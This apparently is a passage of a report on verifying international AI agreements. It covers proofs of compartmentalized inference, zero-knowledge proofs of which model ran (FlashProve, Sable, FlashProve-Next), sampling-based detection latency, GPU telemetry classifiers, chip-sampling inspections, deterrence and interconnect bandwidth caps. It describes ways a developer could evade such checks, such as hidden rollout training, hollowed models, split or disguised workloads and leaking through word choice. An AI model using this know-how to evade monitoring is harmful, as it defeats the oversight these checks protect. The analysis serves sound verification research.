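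Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a rule that does not depend on knowing the model. The prover freezes its weights and code, then shows that its work divides into separate jobs. Each job must be reproducible from the frozen files with limited input, output and computation. Reuter and colleagues call such work compartmentalized and argue that inference naturally has this property, while frontier training cannot have it.

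Limits on input, computation and output set well above the largest request would still be far below what a training run needs. A very long request of a million tokens contains only 2 megabytes of input, at two bytes per token. A training run on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, needs 2 terabytes, a million times as much. Training also takes about three times as much computation per token, so the run needs roughly three million times as much computation as the request. The answer to the request might take a few kilobytes, while a trained model with a trillion two-byte weights takes 2 terabytes.

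The prover might divide the training run into a million jobs, each as small as a request. But every job after the first would need the updated weights and optimizer state from the one before. These are not among the frozen files, so they would count as input. For a trillion-weight model, they take up 10 terabytes, five million times the size of the million-token request.

Reuter and colleagues argue that even a training method designed to evade the limits would fail, and that developers could prove compliance without revealing confidential information. Their argument covers frontier training, but smaller training jobs are harder to exclude. Many developers fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, without changing the original weights. An adapter with ten million weights has a training state of about 100 megabytes, only 50 times the size of the million-token request.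 An hour of video can take a gigabyte, so services that handle video would need looser limits, and an adapter's training state would easily fit within them.

The prover will also want to replace its frozen files when it releases a new model. If it could replace them every hour, it could put the latest training state into each new version, so the agreement would have to restrict how often the files may change. The verifier also can't tell from the limits which model is running. A dangerous model the prover has already trained would pass as easily as model A, so a rule that permits only approved models needs the list as well.

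Even a lawful inference job can contribute to forbidden training elsewhere. Developers now train models partly on rollouts, the models' own attempts at solving problems, and generating rollouts is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a developer that generates rollouts on the 95 percent of its chips under verification and calculates the model updates on a hidden 5 percent. This might be almost as efficient as ordinary training. The developer would have to keep loading new versions of the model onto the monitored chips. Limits on incoming data would slow this down, and a list of approved models would forbid it. The developer might also have to send some rollouts that don't match the declared model past network taps. According to the essay, existing proposals leave enough slack that a developer could probably work around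 these obstacles.

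## Proving which model ran without revealing it

Re-execution needs a machine that holds both the weights and the recorded exchange, so the audit environment needs heavy protection. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover would do all the heavy computing on its own machines. It would run model A, produce a file showing that the recorded answer follows from the committed weights, and send the file to the verifier. The verifier could check the file on its own computers with its own software, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

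### How the proof works

Such a proof supports only the claim that a model with a given fingerprint produces a given answer to a given question. A usable proof system needs three properties. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means a dishonest prover has practically no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

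Before the 14:05 exchange, the prover commits to the weights of model A. This commitment fixes the weights as a hash does, but it also lets the prover prove facts about them without revealing them. After the exchange, the prover runs the customer's question through the model, records the intermediate numbers and commits to that record too. It then has to show that each number follows correctly from earlier ones.

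The verifier can check billions of steps by looking at a few places in the record, because the prover has to write it in a form that spreads errors. Suppose the record contains only the numbers 3 and 5. They define a straight line, which continues 7, 9, 11. If the prover changes the 5 to a 6, the line continues 9, 12, 15, and every number after the first is different. Real systems use polynomials, whose curves can pass through a huge number of points, and turn the model's arithmetic into equations that the curves must satisfy. One wrong step breaks an equation at almost every place along the curve, so a few random checks will expose it.

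A hash of the committed record determines which places to check, so the prover can't know them in advance. The prover could keep altering the record until the hash selects harmless places, but designers make this extremely unlikely to succeed. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calculates an error of about one in 10^31 for each round of a recent system. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover also mixes random numbers into the record so that the values the verifier sees don't reveal the weights.

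### From zkLLM to FlashProve

Generating these proofs used to be very slow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 for one proof about a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, one chip could make about 108 proofs a day. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from a model with 400 billion weights.

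On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for provable inference. The company had publicly committed to building such a prototype. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, it would let auditors tell whether the model in service is the one that outsiders evaluated. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

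They tested it on the same model as VerInf, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, in a version with 4-bit weights. This mixture-of-experts model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The prover loads the weights a layer at a time, so it needs only one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, plus about 290 gigabytes in the host computer. It processes about 110 tokens a second, or an average of one 1,024-token request every nine seconds. It works through 24 requests together, so a batch takes nearly four minutes.

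Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, thousands of times larger than the text it covers. Checking one requires no AI chips and takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on a single thread, so a verifier with many proofs would finish sooner by checking them at the same time, one per thread.

Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment lasts for only about 16 million requests because every batch of proofs uses up some of the protection that hides the weights. Once it reaches that limit, the prover has to publish a new commitment, and somebody has to confirm that it belongs to the same model.

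### What a sample of proofs would cost

FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time per token as the inference program vLLM running the same model on eight H100s, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. No operator would accept that for every answer, but the prover would need to prove only the exchanges that the verifier randomly chooses to challenge. If the prover sets aside 0.1 percent of its capacity, it can prove about one in 72,000 of its tokens (0.001 ÷ 72).

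At a site with 100,000 H100s, 100 chips would make about 930,000 proofs a day. These proofs would fill about 17 terabytes, and the verifier could keep up using about 225 processor threads. The commitment would run out after 18 days. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, each proof would cost a little under one cent. With zkLLM, 100 A100s could make only about 10,800 proofs a day, even for a smaller model.

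The ratio of 72 may not carry over to a real service. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the benchmark compares proving with processing prompts. Writing an answer usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead relative to all of a service's work could be lower, and the sample could be correspondingly larger.

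Length is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, while the average prompt in Cankaya's traffic data has about 5,400. Solberg's system, Sable, which has a different design, took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove 16,384. The longer text took only 8 percent more time per token, so medium-length conversations may not take much longer per token to prove. Neither system comes close to handling a request of a million tokens.

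By default, a proof also covers only part of the answer. FlashProve processes a window of 1,024 tokens but confirms only one, the model's top choice for the next token. The site would then confirm about one token for every 74 million it processed. The designers also tested checking every token of a reply, which caused no measurable loss of speed but used a looser rule.

### Whole numbers and floating-point numbers

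The looser rule is necessary because proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which they round at almost every step. FlashProve therefore proves the output of an integer version of the model. Solberg reports that this version chose a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions on two sets of text. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token answer would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts if the mismatches were independent. None of the 192 ordinary replies in Ticong's account matched the integer model at every position, which is unsurprising given these rates.

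An honest operator with ordinary serving software would thus fail almost every strict check of a whole answer. It would have to serve the integer version to its customers to pass. The loss in quality might be tolerable. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and within 1.7 points on a mathematics test. FlashProve reports no such tests. The operator would still have to rebuild its serving software around a format chosen for proofs.

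Using FlashProve would also mean giving up random word choice, because it covers only deterministic choice. Sable can prove that the operator drew each word correctly from an agreed seed and that the answer stopped where it should. FlashProve accepts an answer that the operator cut short as if it were complete.

The looser rule would let the operator keep its ordinary software, and the proof would accept words that are not the integer model's top choice if they fall within a set limit. Acceptance then does not establish how the text was produced, as Ticong notes, because a similar model might have written it. The rule also lets information leak through word choice, which exact re-execution prevents.

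Song, an independent researcher, takes another approach with FlashProve-Next. The operator's software runs unchanged and records its floating-point numbers. The prover then shows that the numbers in randomly chosen pieces of the computation lie within the rounding error expected of each piece alone. In tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic failed this check.

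However, the default settings let an operator skip just under half of the computation in every answer, or replace just under half of the words, without ever failing the check. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proofs would take about 6.6 times the resources. The approach is more useful to a customer worried about receiving a cheaper model than to a verifier worried that a state is hiding a small amount of forbidden work.

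| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test model | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion weights | 0.6 billion weights |
| Proving time on one GPU | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds for one reply |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB | 8 MB |
| Checking time | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Arithmetic | Integer version | Integer version | Ordinary floating-point, within limits |
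| Hides the weights | Yes | No | By design, but a full security proof for the tested version is missing |

Exact re-execution already works with ordinary floating-point software, so it is probably easier for the operator in the near term. A proof, however, requires less trust in the hardware that does the checking.

### What the verifier still sees

FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, such as the number of layers, which companies may also want to keep secret. Infobae adds that how long a proof takes to generate might reveal something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of this version. Song identifies a related leak in systems that prove an integer version of the model. An honest prover sometimes can't produce a proof because the integer version disagrees with the original, and whether this happens depends on hidden numbers inside the model.

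The verifier also needs the question and the answer to check a FlashProve proof. A customer checking their own conversation already has both, but a regulator or rival state would be reading somebody else's conversation. To prevent this, the proof would have to keep the text hidden and show that it matches the hash from the network tap. This may not add much work. Solberg has already built the necessary component for another purpose, using BLAKE3, one of the hash functions that Amodo tested for taps. The core of that calculation takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block, so 200 kilobytes of recorded packets would take around 10 milliseconds. Nobody has yet combined such a component with a zero-knowledge proof of a large model.

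### Proofs of training

Proofs of training lag further behind, and most published work covers inference or the fine-tuning of small adapters. If FlashProve's ratio of 72 also held for training, which nobody has shown, proving all of a 100-day training run would occupy the same cluster for almost 20 years. At that ratio, 0.1 percent of the run's compute would be enough to prove one or two steps of a 100,000-step run.

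The mismatch between number formats would also matter more in training, because a small difference carries over into all later steps, whereas every inference request starts from the same weights. The developer would probably have to train from the start in a format that the proof system can follow. For now, replaying sampled steps in an audit environment is the more realistic check.

### When the proof system is wrong

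A mistake in a proof system's design or software can let a forged proof pass. Such errors can be catastrophic, according to *ArkLib*, which describes a Lean library for checking these systems by computer.

Errors can arise because proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 13 hours, 15 is the same as 2, so a prover could replace a 2 with a 15 and every equation would still balance. Sable's numbers wrap at about 2.1 billion, and some sums inside a large model reach about a billion. Solberg therefore sets a limit on every quantity and proves that no sum within the limits can wrap.

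The program that a proof certifies can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) concerns a proof that Google published about a secret quantum circuit, a design for a computation on a quantum computer. A simulator checked the circuit, and the proof certified limits on the circuit's size. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the simulator as well as the cryptography. Similarly, a proof of inference is reliable only if the program that describes the model is correct.

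FlashProve uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to guard against errors. It includes Lean proofs that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and a Lean verifier proven to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so FlashProve also includes a faster one in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, but the C++ version has no formal guarantee. It would be sensible to run the Lean version on any proof that matters in a dispute, and that version could also recheck old proofs if somebody found a bug.

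The prover software has no formal guarantee either. A bug in it should not make a false claim pass a correct verifier, but it could leak weights. Song also notes that the Lean theorems cover single requests, and that nobody has formalised zero knowledge for batches. The headline speed of 110 tokens a second comes from batches of 24, which the machine-checked guarantee of secrecy does not cover.

People still have to read the Lean statements and decide whether they describe the right claim. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match. Anthropic's model Claude helped optimise the system, which gave the designers another reason to write statements that people can audit. The code's public page describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying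 a TechCrunch report, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof connects an answer to a commitment, but the verifier also has to know which model the commitment represents. An operator could commit to a forbidden model and call it model A. Anyone can check the commitment for an openly published model by recomputing Sable's commitment from the weights, but for a secret model, a party the verifier trusts has to confirm that the commitment matches. An attested enclave could perhaps test the model and compute its commitment in the same session. Even then, the proof would not show whether the customer used model A for a permitted purpose.

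A proof also does not show how the provider used its chips. In Song's formulation, it shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. Undeclared jobs could therefore run alongside model A, as they can alongside an attested enclave.

Counting the proved workloads would not settle this either. Song cites Gong, Liu and Li's Hollow-LLM attack on systems whose architecture is public but whose weights are secret. The operator fills most of a nominally huge model with zeros or simple patterns, so it needs far less computing than its size suggests. The proofs would be valid, and a verifier who estimated computing time from the model's size would believe the chips were busy. The operator could use the saved time for forbidden training. This would be harder if the verifier accepted only commitments to models that somebody has tested.

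## How long a violation goes undetected

One proof or one repeated computation checks one record, while a large data centre may produce millions of records a day. The verifier therefore checks a sample, and a violation can continue until the sample happens to include part of it. Detection latency is the time from the start of a violation to the moment the verifier has usable evidence of it. It has four parts:

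- The recording delay lasts until the verifier holds a hash that covers the violation. A network tap can send one within seconds, but if each hash covered a month of traffic, the delay could be a month.
- The sampling wait lasts until the verifier challenges a bad record.
- The examination time is how long the audit environment needs to check that record. A chat answer may take minutes, while replaying 2,000 steps of a large training run could occupy a rack of 72 chips for nine months.
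- The parties then need time to rule out error, because a faulty chip or an incomplete record can look like cheating.

### From checks to days

The sampling wait follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a share p of the records is bad and that a check always exposes a bad record. One randomly chosen check misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

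P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Cankaya and colleagues use this formula to show that 3,200 challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing misreporting that affects 0.1 percent of records. The formula does not include the total number of records, so a site with a billion records needs no more checks than a site with a million if p is the same. But a fixed number of bad records is a smaller share of the total at a larger site. A thousand bad records a day are 0.1 percent of a million and 0.001 percent of 100 million.

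To turn checks into days, let r be the number of checks a day and s their sensitivity, the chance that checking a bad record exposes it. Each check succeeds with probability ps, so the verifier needs 1/(ps) checks on average, which takes

1/(prs) days.

For 95 percent confidence, the chance that every check misses has to fall to 5 percent. When ps is small, (1 − ps)^n is very close to e^(−psn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The verifier then needs about 3/(ps) checks, which takes

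3/(prs) days.

Suppose that 0.1 percent of records are bad and checks are perfect. One chip running the 2024 proof system zkLLM could do 108 checks a day. At that rate, the verifier would find a bad record after 9 days on average, and would reach 95 percent confidence by day 28. At 1,080 checks a day, these waits fall to about 1 day and 3 days. The table gives the average wait and then the wait for 95 percent confidence.

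| Share of records that are bad | 108 checks a day | 1,080 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 hours; 3 days | 2 hours; 7 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 days; 28 days | 1 day; 3 days |
| 0.01% | 93 days; 277 days | 9 days; 28 days |
| 0.001% | 2.5 years; 7.6 years | 93 days; 277 days |

Lower sensitivity has the same effect as fewer checks. If each check exposes a bad record only one time in ten, 1,080 checks are equivalent to 108 perfect ones.

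More checks shorten only the sampling wait. If the parties need two weeks to rule out an error, going from 108 to 1,080 checks a day cuts the average latency from about 23 days to 15. Another tenfold increase would save less than a day, so the verifier would do better to spend the money on resolving disputes faster.

### A violation that lasts one day

The table is for a prover that cheats at a steady rate, but a prover might cheat for only a single day. Suppose the cheating affects 1 percent of that day's records. If the verifier makes 1,080 checks across all of that day's records, it misses the cheating with probability 0.99^1080, or about one in 50,000. With 108 checks, it would miss the cheating about one time in three.

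If the verifier still makes 1,080 checks a day but draws them from a year's pooled records, the burst makes up 1 percent of one 365th of the pool, or about 0.0027 percent. Detecting it with 95 percent confidence then takes about 101 days. Over a full year, the verifier would still make about 1,080 checks on the records from the day of the burst, so pooling delays detection but doesn't make it less likely in the end.

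The verifier can avoid this delay by drawing a separate sample from each day's records. But if it never goes back to old records, it will never detect a burst that the daily sample missed. A sensible verifier would probably use most of its checks on new records and the rest on the archive.

The IAEA makes a similar distinction in its nuclear safeguards glossary. In an abrupt diversion, a state removes enough material for a bomb in a single action. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up over an accounting period. Inspections during the period can reveal an abrupt diversion, while a protracted one may become apparent only when inspectors balance the accounts.

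### When the formulas are too optimistic

The formulas assume that the verifier chooses records at random. The verifier must also choose them after the hashes arrive, because a prover who knew that the verifier never checked Sunday's records would do its forbidden training on Sundays.

Even random selection can be slow to detect a violation if some records represent much more chip time than others. Suppose a site produces a million records a day, and ten of them conceal a training job that takes 1 percent of the site's chip time. If every record is equally likely to be selected, each check has a 0.001 percent chance of finding the job, and a verifier making 1,080 checks a day takes 93 days on average to find it. If the verifier instead selects records in proportion to the chip time behind them, the chance rises to 1 percent and the average wait falls to about two hours. Selecting records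 this way requires a measurement of chip time that the prover cannot falsify.

The formulas also assume that the records are complete. If data leave through a cable without a tap, or a job runs in a hidden data centre or on chips that no device records, p is zero and no amount of sampling will detect the violation.

Finally, a single bad record has to be enough to reveal the violation, which is not true of every violation. An operator that smuggles data out through its choice of words can keep every answer within the checker's tolerance. A customer could split a forbidden project into questions that each look innocent.

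A violation that spans several records can go undetected for years if the verifier samples records independently. Suppose a site produces a million records a day, of which 1,000 are bad, and these form 500 pairs that look suspicious only when someone reads both halves together. A verifier that independently picks 1,080 records a day has about a 1 in 1,700 chance each day of getting both halves of a bad pair, so the average wait is nearly five years. If it knew which records belonged together, it could challenge 540 linked pairs a day and would find a bad pair in about two days. But the prover supplies the manifest that links the records, and a cheating prover would leave those links out. The verifier can partly get around this by challenging whole batches or all the records from one account.

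Sensitivity can also be misleading, because a screening program that catches half of all violations might catch every violation of one kind and none of another. With 1,080 checks a day and p = 0.1 percent, the formula gives an average wait of about two days, but a cheater who knows which kind the program misses can avoid detection indefinitely, even if the same program runs more checks.

### False alarms

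Honest records sometimes fail a check. If 0.1 percent of them do, 1,080 checks a day produce about one false alarm a day, or nearly 400 a year. At a site where 0.1 percent of records are bad, perfectly sensitive checks also produce about one true alarm a day, so only half of the alarms are genuine. At an honest site, every alarm is false, and if each takes two weeks to resolve, about 15 investigations will be open at any time.

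The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the method. Exact re-execution should raise few false alarms when the prover has recorded its settings correctly. OVIG, a training check, has a false-alarm rate of 1.1 percent, which would mean about 12 false alarms in 1,080 checks.

Repeating a failed check on separate equipment removes many random faults. If two independent checks each fail an honest record one time in 1,000, both will fail it about one time in a million. At 1,080 records a day, that happens about once every two and a half years. But if the prover forgot to record a software update, the honest record will fail every time, and somebody has to find the cause.

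A high alarm count can also suggest a violation before anyone has explained the alarms. Over 30 days, an honest site in this example would produce about 32 alarms, usually between 26 and 38. A site where 0.1 percent of records are bad would produce about 65, which would be strong evidence that something had changed. Counting works less well for small violations because the expected number rises only to about 36 if 0.01 percent of records are bad, which is within normal variation. The verifier also has to know the normal alarm rate, which a prover could inflate in advance by causing harmless faults.

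### Faster but weaker evidence

Sampling is slow because the verifier examines only a small share of the records. The alternative is to monitor every chip continuously with a much simpler test. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip or reveal the model or its data.

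The method works because training takes more computation than inference, and so uses more energy. In both, a model processes data forwards to make a prediction, but in training it also works backwards to calculate corrections to its weights, which brings its energy use per token to roughly three times that of inference.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to distinguish training from the other workloads. It was right 98.2 percent of the time with 30 seconds of data and almost as accurate with 5 seconds. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a monitoring system could raise an alert within 15 seconds.

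An alert is not necessarily usable evidence, however, because the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of stretches without training. At one verdict every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, a chip doing no training would set off about 88 false alarms daily. A site with 100,000 such chips would have nearly nine million. The verifier could wait for several alerts in a row or raise the threshold for an alert, but would then detect real training more slowly or less often. Waiting also does little good if the classifier consistently mistakes a particular lawful workload for training.

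The classifier's accuracy also falls against an operator who knows how it works and disguises training accordingly. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in new ways, then retrained the classifier on those disguises. It learned to recognise every disguise it had seen, but did worse on some new ones.

All these results assume that the operator cannot forge the measurements. Preventing forgery would require protected hardware to read and sign the measurements, and a way to confirm that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari did not build either. They also used machines with at most eight GPUs, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

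Re-execution is slower than telemetry, but its result is much harder to dispute. The two methods could be combined by using telemetry to help choose which records to check by re-execution. Suppose 0.1 percent of records conceal training, and telemetry flags records at the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, including 98.9 percent of those that involve training. About 3 percent of the flagged records would then conceal training, 31 times the share among all records. With 54 checks a day on flagged records, it would take about 14 hours on average to reach one that conceals training.

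The verifier could run another 54 checks a day on records chosen at random. Even if the operator deceived the telemetry completely, the verifier would then find the violation in about 19 days on average. A verifier that relied only on the flags might never find it.

### How much time a violator needs

Whether nine days is fast enough depends on what the violator can do in that time. The IAEA plans nuclear inspections by comparing detection time with conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates of conversion time in the IAEA's glossary assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested the other components. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares these estimates with the agency's timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should discover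 a diversion.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Cochran found the one-month goal puzzling. It is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need to make the parts from metal, so inspectors could meet the goal and still arrive too late. It is also too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff have to report to its board, and the board has to report to the UN Security Council, before anyone applies pressure. He added that limited resources and resistance from member states made inspections less frequent than the goals required. The agency now tailors its inspections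 to each state.

There is no agreed table of conversion times for AI, and the times would vary enormously. A user of a forbidden model gets an answer in seconds, so detection can only deter such use or stop it from continuing. In the worst case for edge taps, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A large training run may take 100 days.

Cochran's point about diplomacy also applies here, since the time available for detection is the time the violator needs to finish minus the time others need to respond. If a training run takes 100 days and the other parties need 30 days to stop it, the verifier has 70 days. With 108 perfect checks a day, it could find a violation that affects 0.04 percent of records in that time with 95 percent confidence. This leaves no time to examine the record or rule out an error, so either the verifier would have to make more checks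 a day or the violation would have to affect a larger share of records.

### Sampling chips instead of records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a sampling scheme for large training runs that needs no network taps. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each AI chip would copy the part of a model's weights held in the chip's memory. The software would keep a hash of the copy, and the prover would store the copy and a record of the training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the prover would have to show which training run produced the weights.

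The chance that one inspected chip reveals a forbidden run is

(H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fM))

H is the limit on computing operations, a is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the prover owns. The run therefore needs H/(aT) chips, and dividing by C gives their share of the prover's chips, which corresponds to p in the earlier formulas. The second factor, which corresponds to sensitivity, is the chance that a chip has saved at least one copy, where f is the number of copies saved per day and M is the number of days between rounds of inspection. With one copy every ten days and monthly inspections, this chance is 95 percent.

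Suppose the prover owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 314 of them, about 0.3 percent, for a year-long run of about 10^25 operations. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections over the year would give the verifier a 90 percent chance of catching the run. A run about 13 times larger would require 60 inspections, while one the size of the run that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require about 24,300.

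Shavit assumed a world total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Cankaya's figures for early 2026 imply that there are already about 15 million AI chips. If those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed, the verifier would need 50% more inspectors. But frontier runs have also grown, which makes them easier to catch.

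A cheater gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit found that stretching a run to 100 times its length reduced the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, because each chip goes through more rounds of inspection. Spreading the run over more chips does not help either, because the total number of saved copies stays the same and they are on more of the chips that an inspector might pick.

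The same is true when the verifier samples records. Suppose a forbidden run needs a million chip-days at a site with 100,000 chips, and its share of the records matches its share of the chips. On 10,000 chips, the run takes 100 days and produces 10 percent of the records, while on 1,000 chips it takes 1,000 days and produces 1 percent. With one perfect check a day, the verifier finds the faster run after 10 days on average and the slower one after 100, when each is about a tenth complete. Even a few checks can therefore catch a large training run early if these assumptions hold, but the harder problem is making the records complete and the checks reliable.

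Shavit's scheme is slower than these figures suggest because it is designed to catch a run within 30 days of its end. A year-long run could remain undetected for 13 months, and by then the prover would have the finished model. Copies of the model saved before the run passes the limit do not prove a violation, so the calculation covers only runs that reach twice the limit. The verifier could act sooner by looking for smaller runs, but halving the size roughly doubles the number of inspections. The scheme also depends on secure chip software that many existing chips cannot run.

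### When the risk of exposure deters

Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced the covert adversary to cryptography and gave a precise measure of deterrence. They define a deterrence factor ε, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If a party cheats, the honest parties detect it with a probability of at least ε times the chance that the cheating would succeed. A cheater may still get away with it, and Aumann and Lindell expect it to weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit. If G is the gain from cheating and L is the loss from exposure, cheating does not pay when

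εL > G

ε depends on how quickly the verifier detects a violation. If the prover needs T days to get what it wants from a violation, the chance that the verifier samples a bad record in time is about 1 − e^(−prsT). Suppose the prover would lose twice as much from exposure as it hopes to gain, so that ε must be more than 50 percent to deter it. With p = 0.1 percent and 108 perfect checks a day, a violation that takes a week has a 53 percent chance of being detected in time, which is just enough for deterrence. A violation that takes three days has only a 28 percent chance, but 1,080 checks a day would raise that to 96 percent.

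The condition εL > G assumes that the cheater keeps its gain after exposure. If exposure also takes the gain away, the chance of detection ε only has to exceed G/(G + L). When the loss is twice the gain, this lowers the requirement from 50 to 33 percent. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker form of deterrence to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. AI violations often resemble this case, because a prover that has finished training a forbidden model can copy the weights and hide them. Reducing what the prover can gain before detection therefore strengthens deterrence even if detection takes just as long.

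Deterrence fails when the gain is greater than the loss, since ε can't exceed 1. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model might go ahead even if it were sure to be caught. Deterrence can also fail if the prover underestimates the chance of detection. The IAEA calls the deterrent effect of its own inspections "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more. A state's G and L are guesses at best, so the formula is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting what a government will do.

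A verifier may also detect a violation but be unable to prove it to anyone else, so the prover can deny it and lose little. In the original covert model, honest parties cannot prove to a judge that somebody cheated. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the protocol to give them a certificate that they can publish without revealing their secret data and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would then deter cheating even if the chance of detection were small. An AI audit could provide similar evidence if a third party's cluster confirmed the verdict and the record matched a hash that the prover had already accepted.

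Slow or unreliable detection can lead a state to cheat even when it would prefer that everyone complied. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that weak verification gives states more reason to break an agreement first, because they fear that others will and because the others are less likely to stop a violation in time. Baker found that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

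## Limiting what can be gained before detection

A verifier that needs nine days to find a bad record can still enforce a rule if nobody can gain much in that time. Designers have proposed slowing violators down by capping data flow between racks, wiping the machines' memory at regular intervals, and requiring declared jobs to account for nearly all of each machine's capacity. These measures work mainly against large training runs.

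### Why training needs fast cables

A developer usually trains a large model by running many copies of it at once. Each copy processes different text and calculates its own gradients. The copies then average their gradients before the next step, because otherwise they would become different models. If a model has a trillion weights and the gradients take one byte per weight, every copy has to send and receive a terabyte at each step. Copies that answer customers have no gradients to average, so they only receive questions and send replies.

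If an agreement lets each rack send and receive 10 megabytes a second, sending a terabyte takes about 28 hours. A ten-second training step that requires each rack to send that much would then take more than a day. The cap would hardly slow a chat service. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that a rack of 72 chips needs about 1.4 megabytes a second to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights.

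How low the cap can go depends on how fast the chips process text. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart calculated this for groups of 128 chips running Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. Each group had to send 131 gigabytes a second during training but only 85 kilobytes a second when reading customers' prompts, about 1.5 million times less. They suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes a second. The rack serving DeepSeek-R1 would need eleven times that, so the cap would have to rise as chips get faster unless operators compress the text. Scher and Thiergart think operators could compress it to less than one bit per token. Even at four bits per token, the rack would need only 360 kilobytes a second.

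To install the cap, engineers would disconnect the compute network between racks and throttle the remaining links. Throttling is necessary because the storage network is also fast. Cankaya estimates its speed at 3,000 gigabits a second for a unit of 256 chips, enough to move a terabyte in about three seconds. Even a basic one-gigabit Ethernet link could carry a terabyte in a little over two hours.

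Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of capping bandwidth between groups of chips as high and expect development to take less than two years. Without seeing any code, weights or customer data, inspectors and cameras could confirm that nobody had added a cable. Each group of chips would also need shielding, so that a hidden radio could not bypass the cap. The cap offers little protection against a state that openly leaves the agreement, because that state could easily restore the fast network.

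### Testing the cap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. They linked two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and installed a program that counted the bytes passing between them. They then ran several kinds of training and inference.

| Job | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2–3 gigabytes a second on average |
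| Training by a low-communication method | Usually none, with spikes of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Answering questions in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Generating an image every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Generating five-second videos | Below 1 megabyte a second, with long gaps between bursts |

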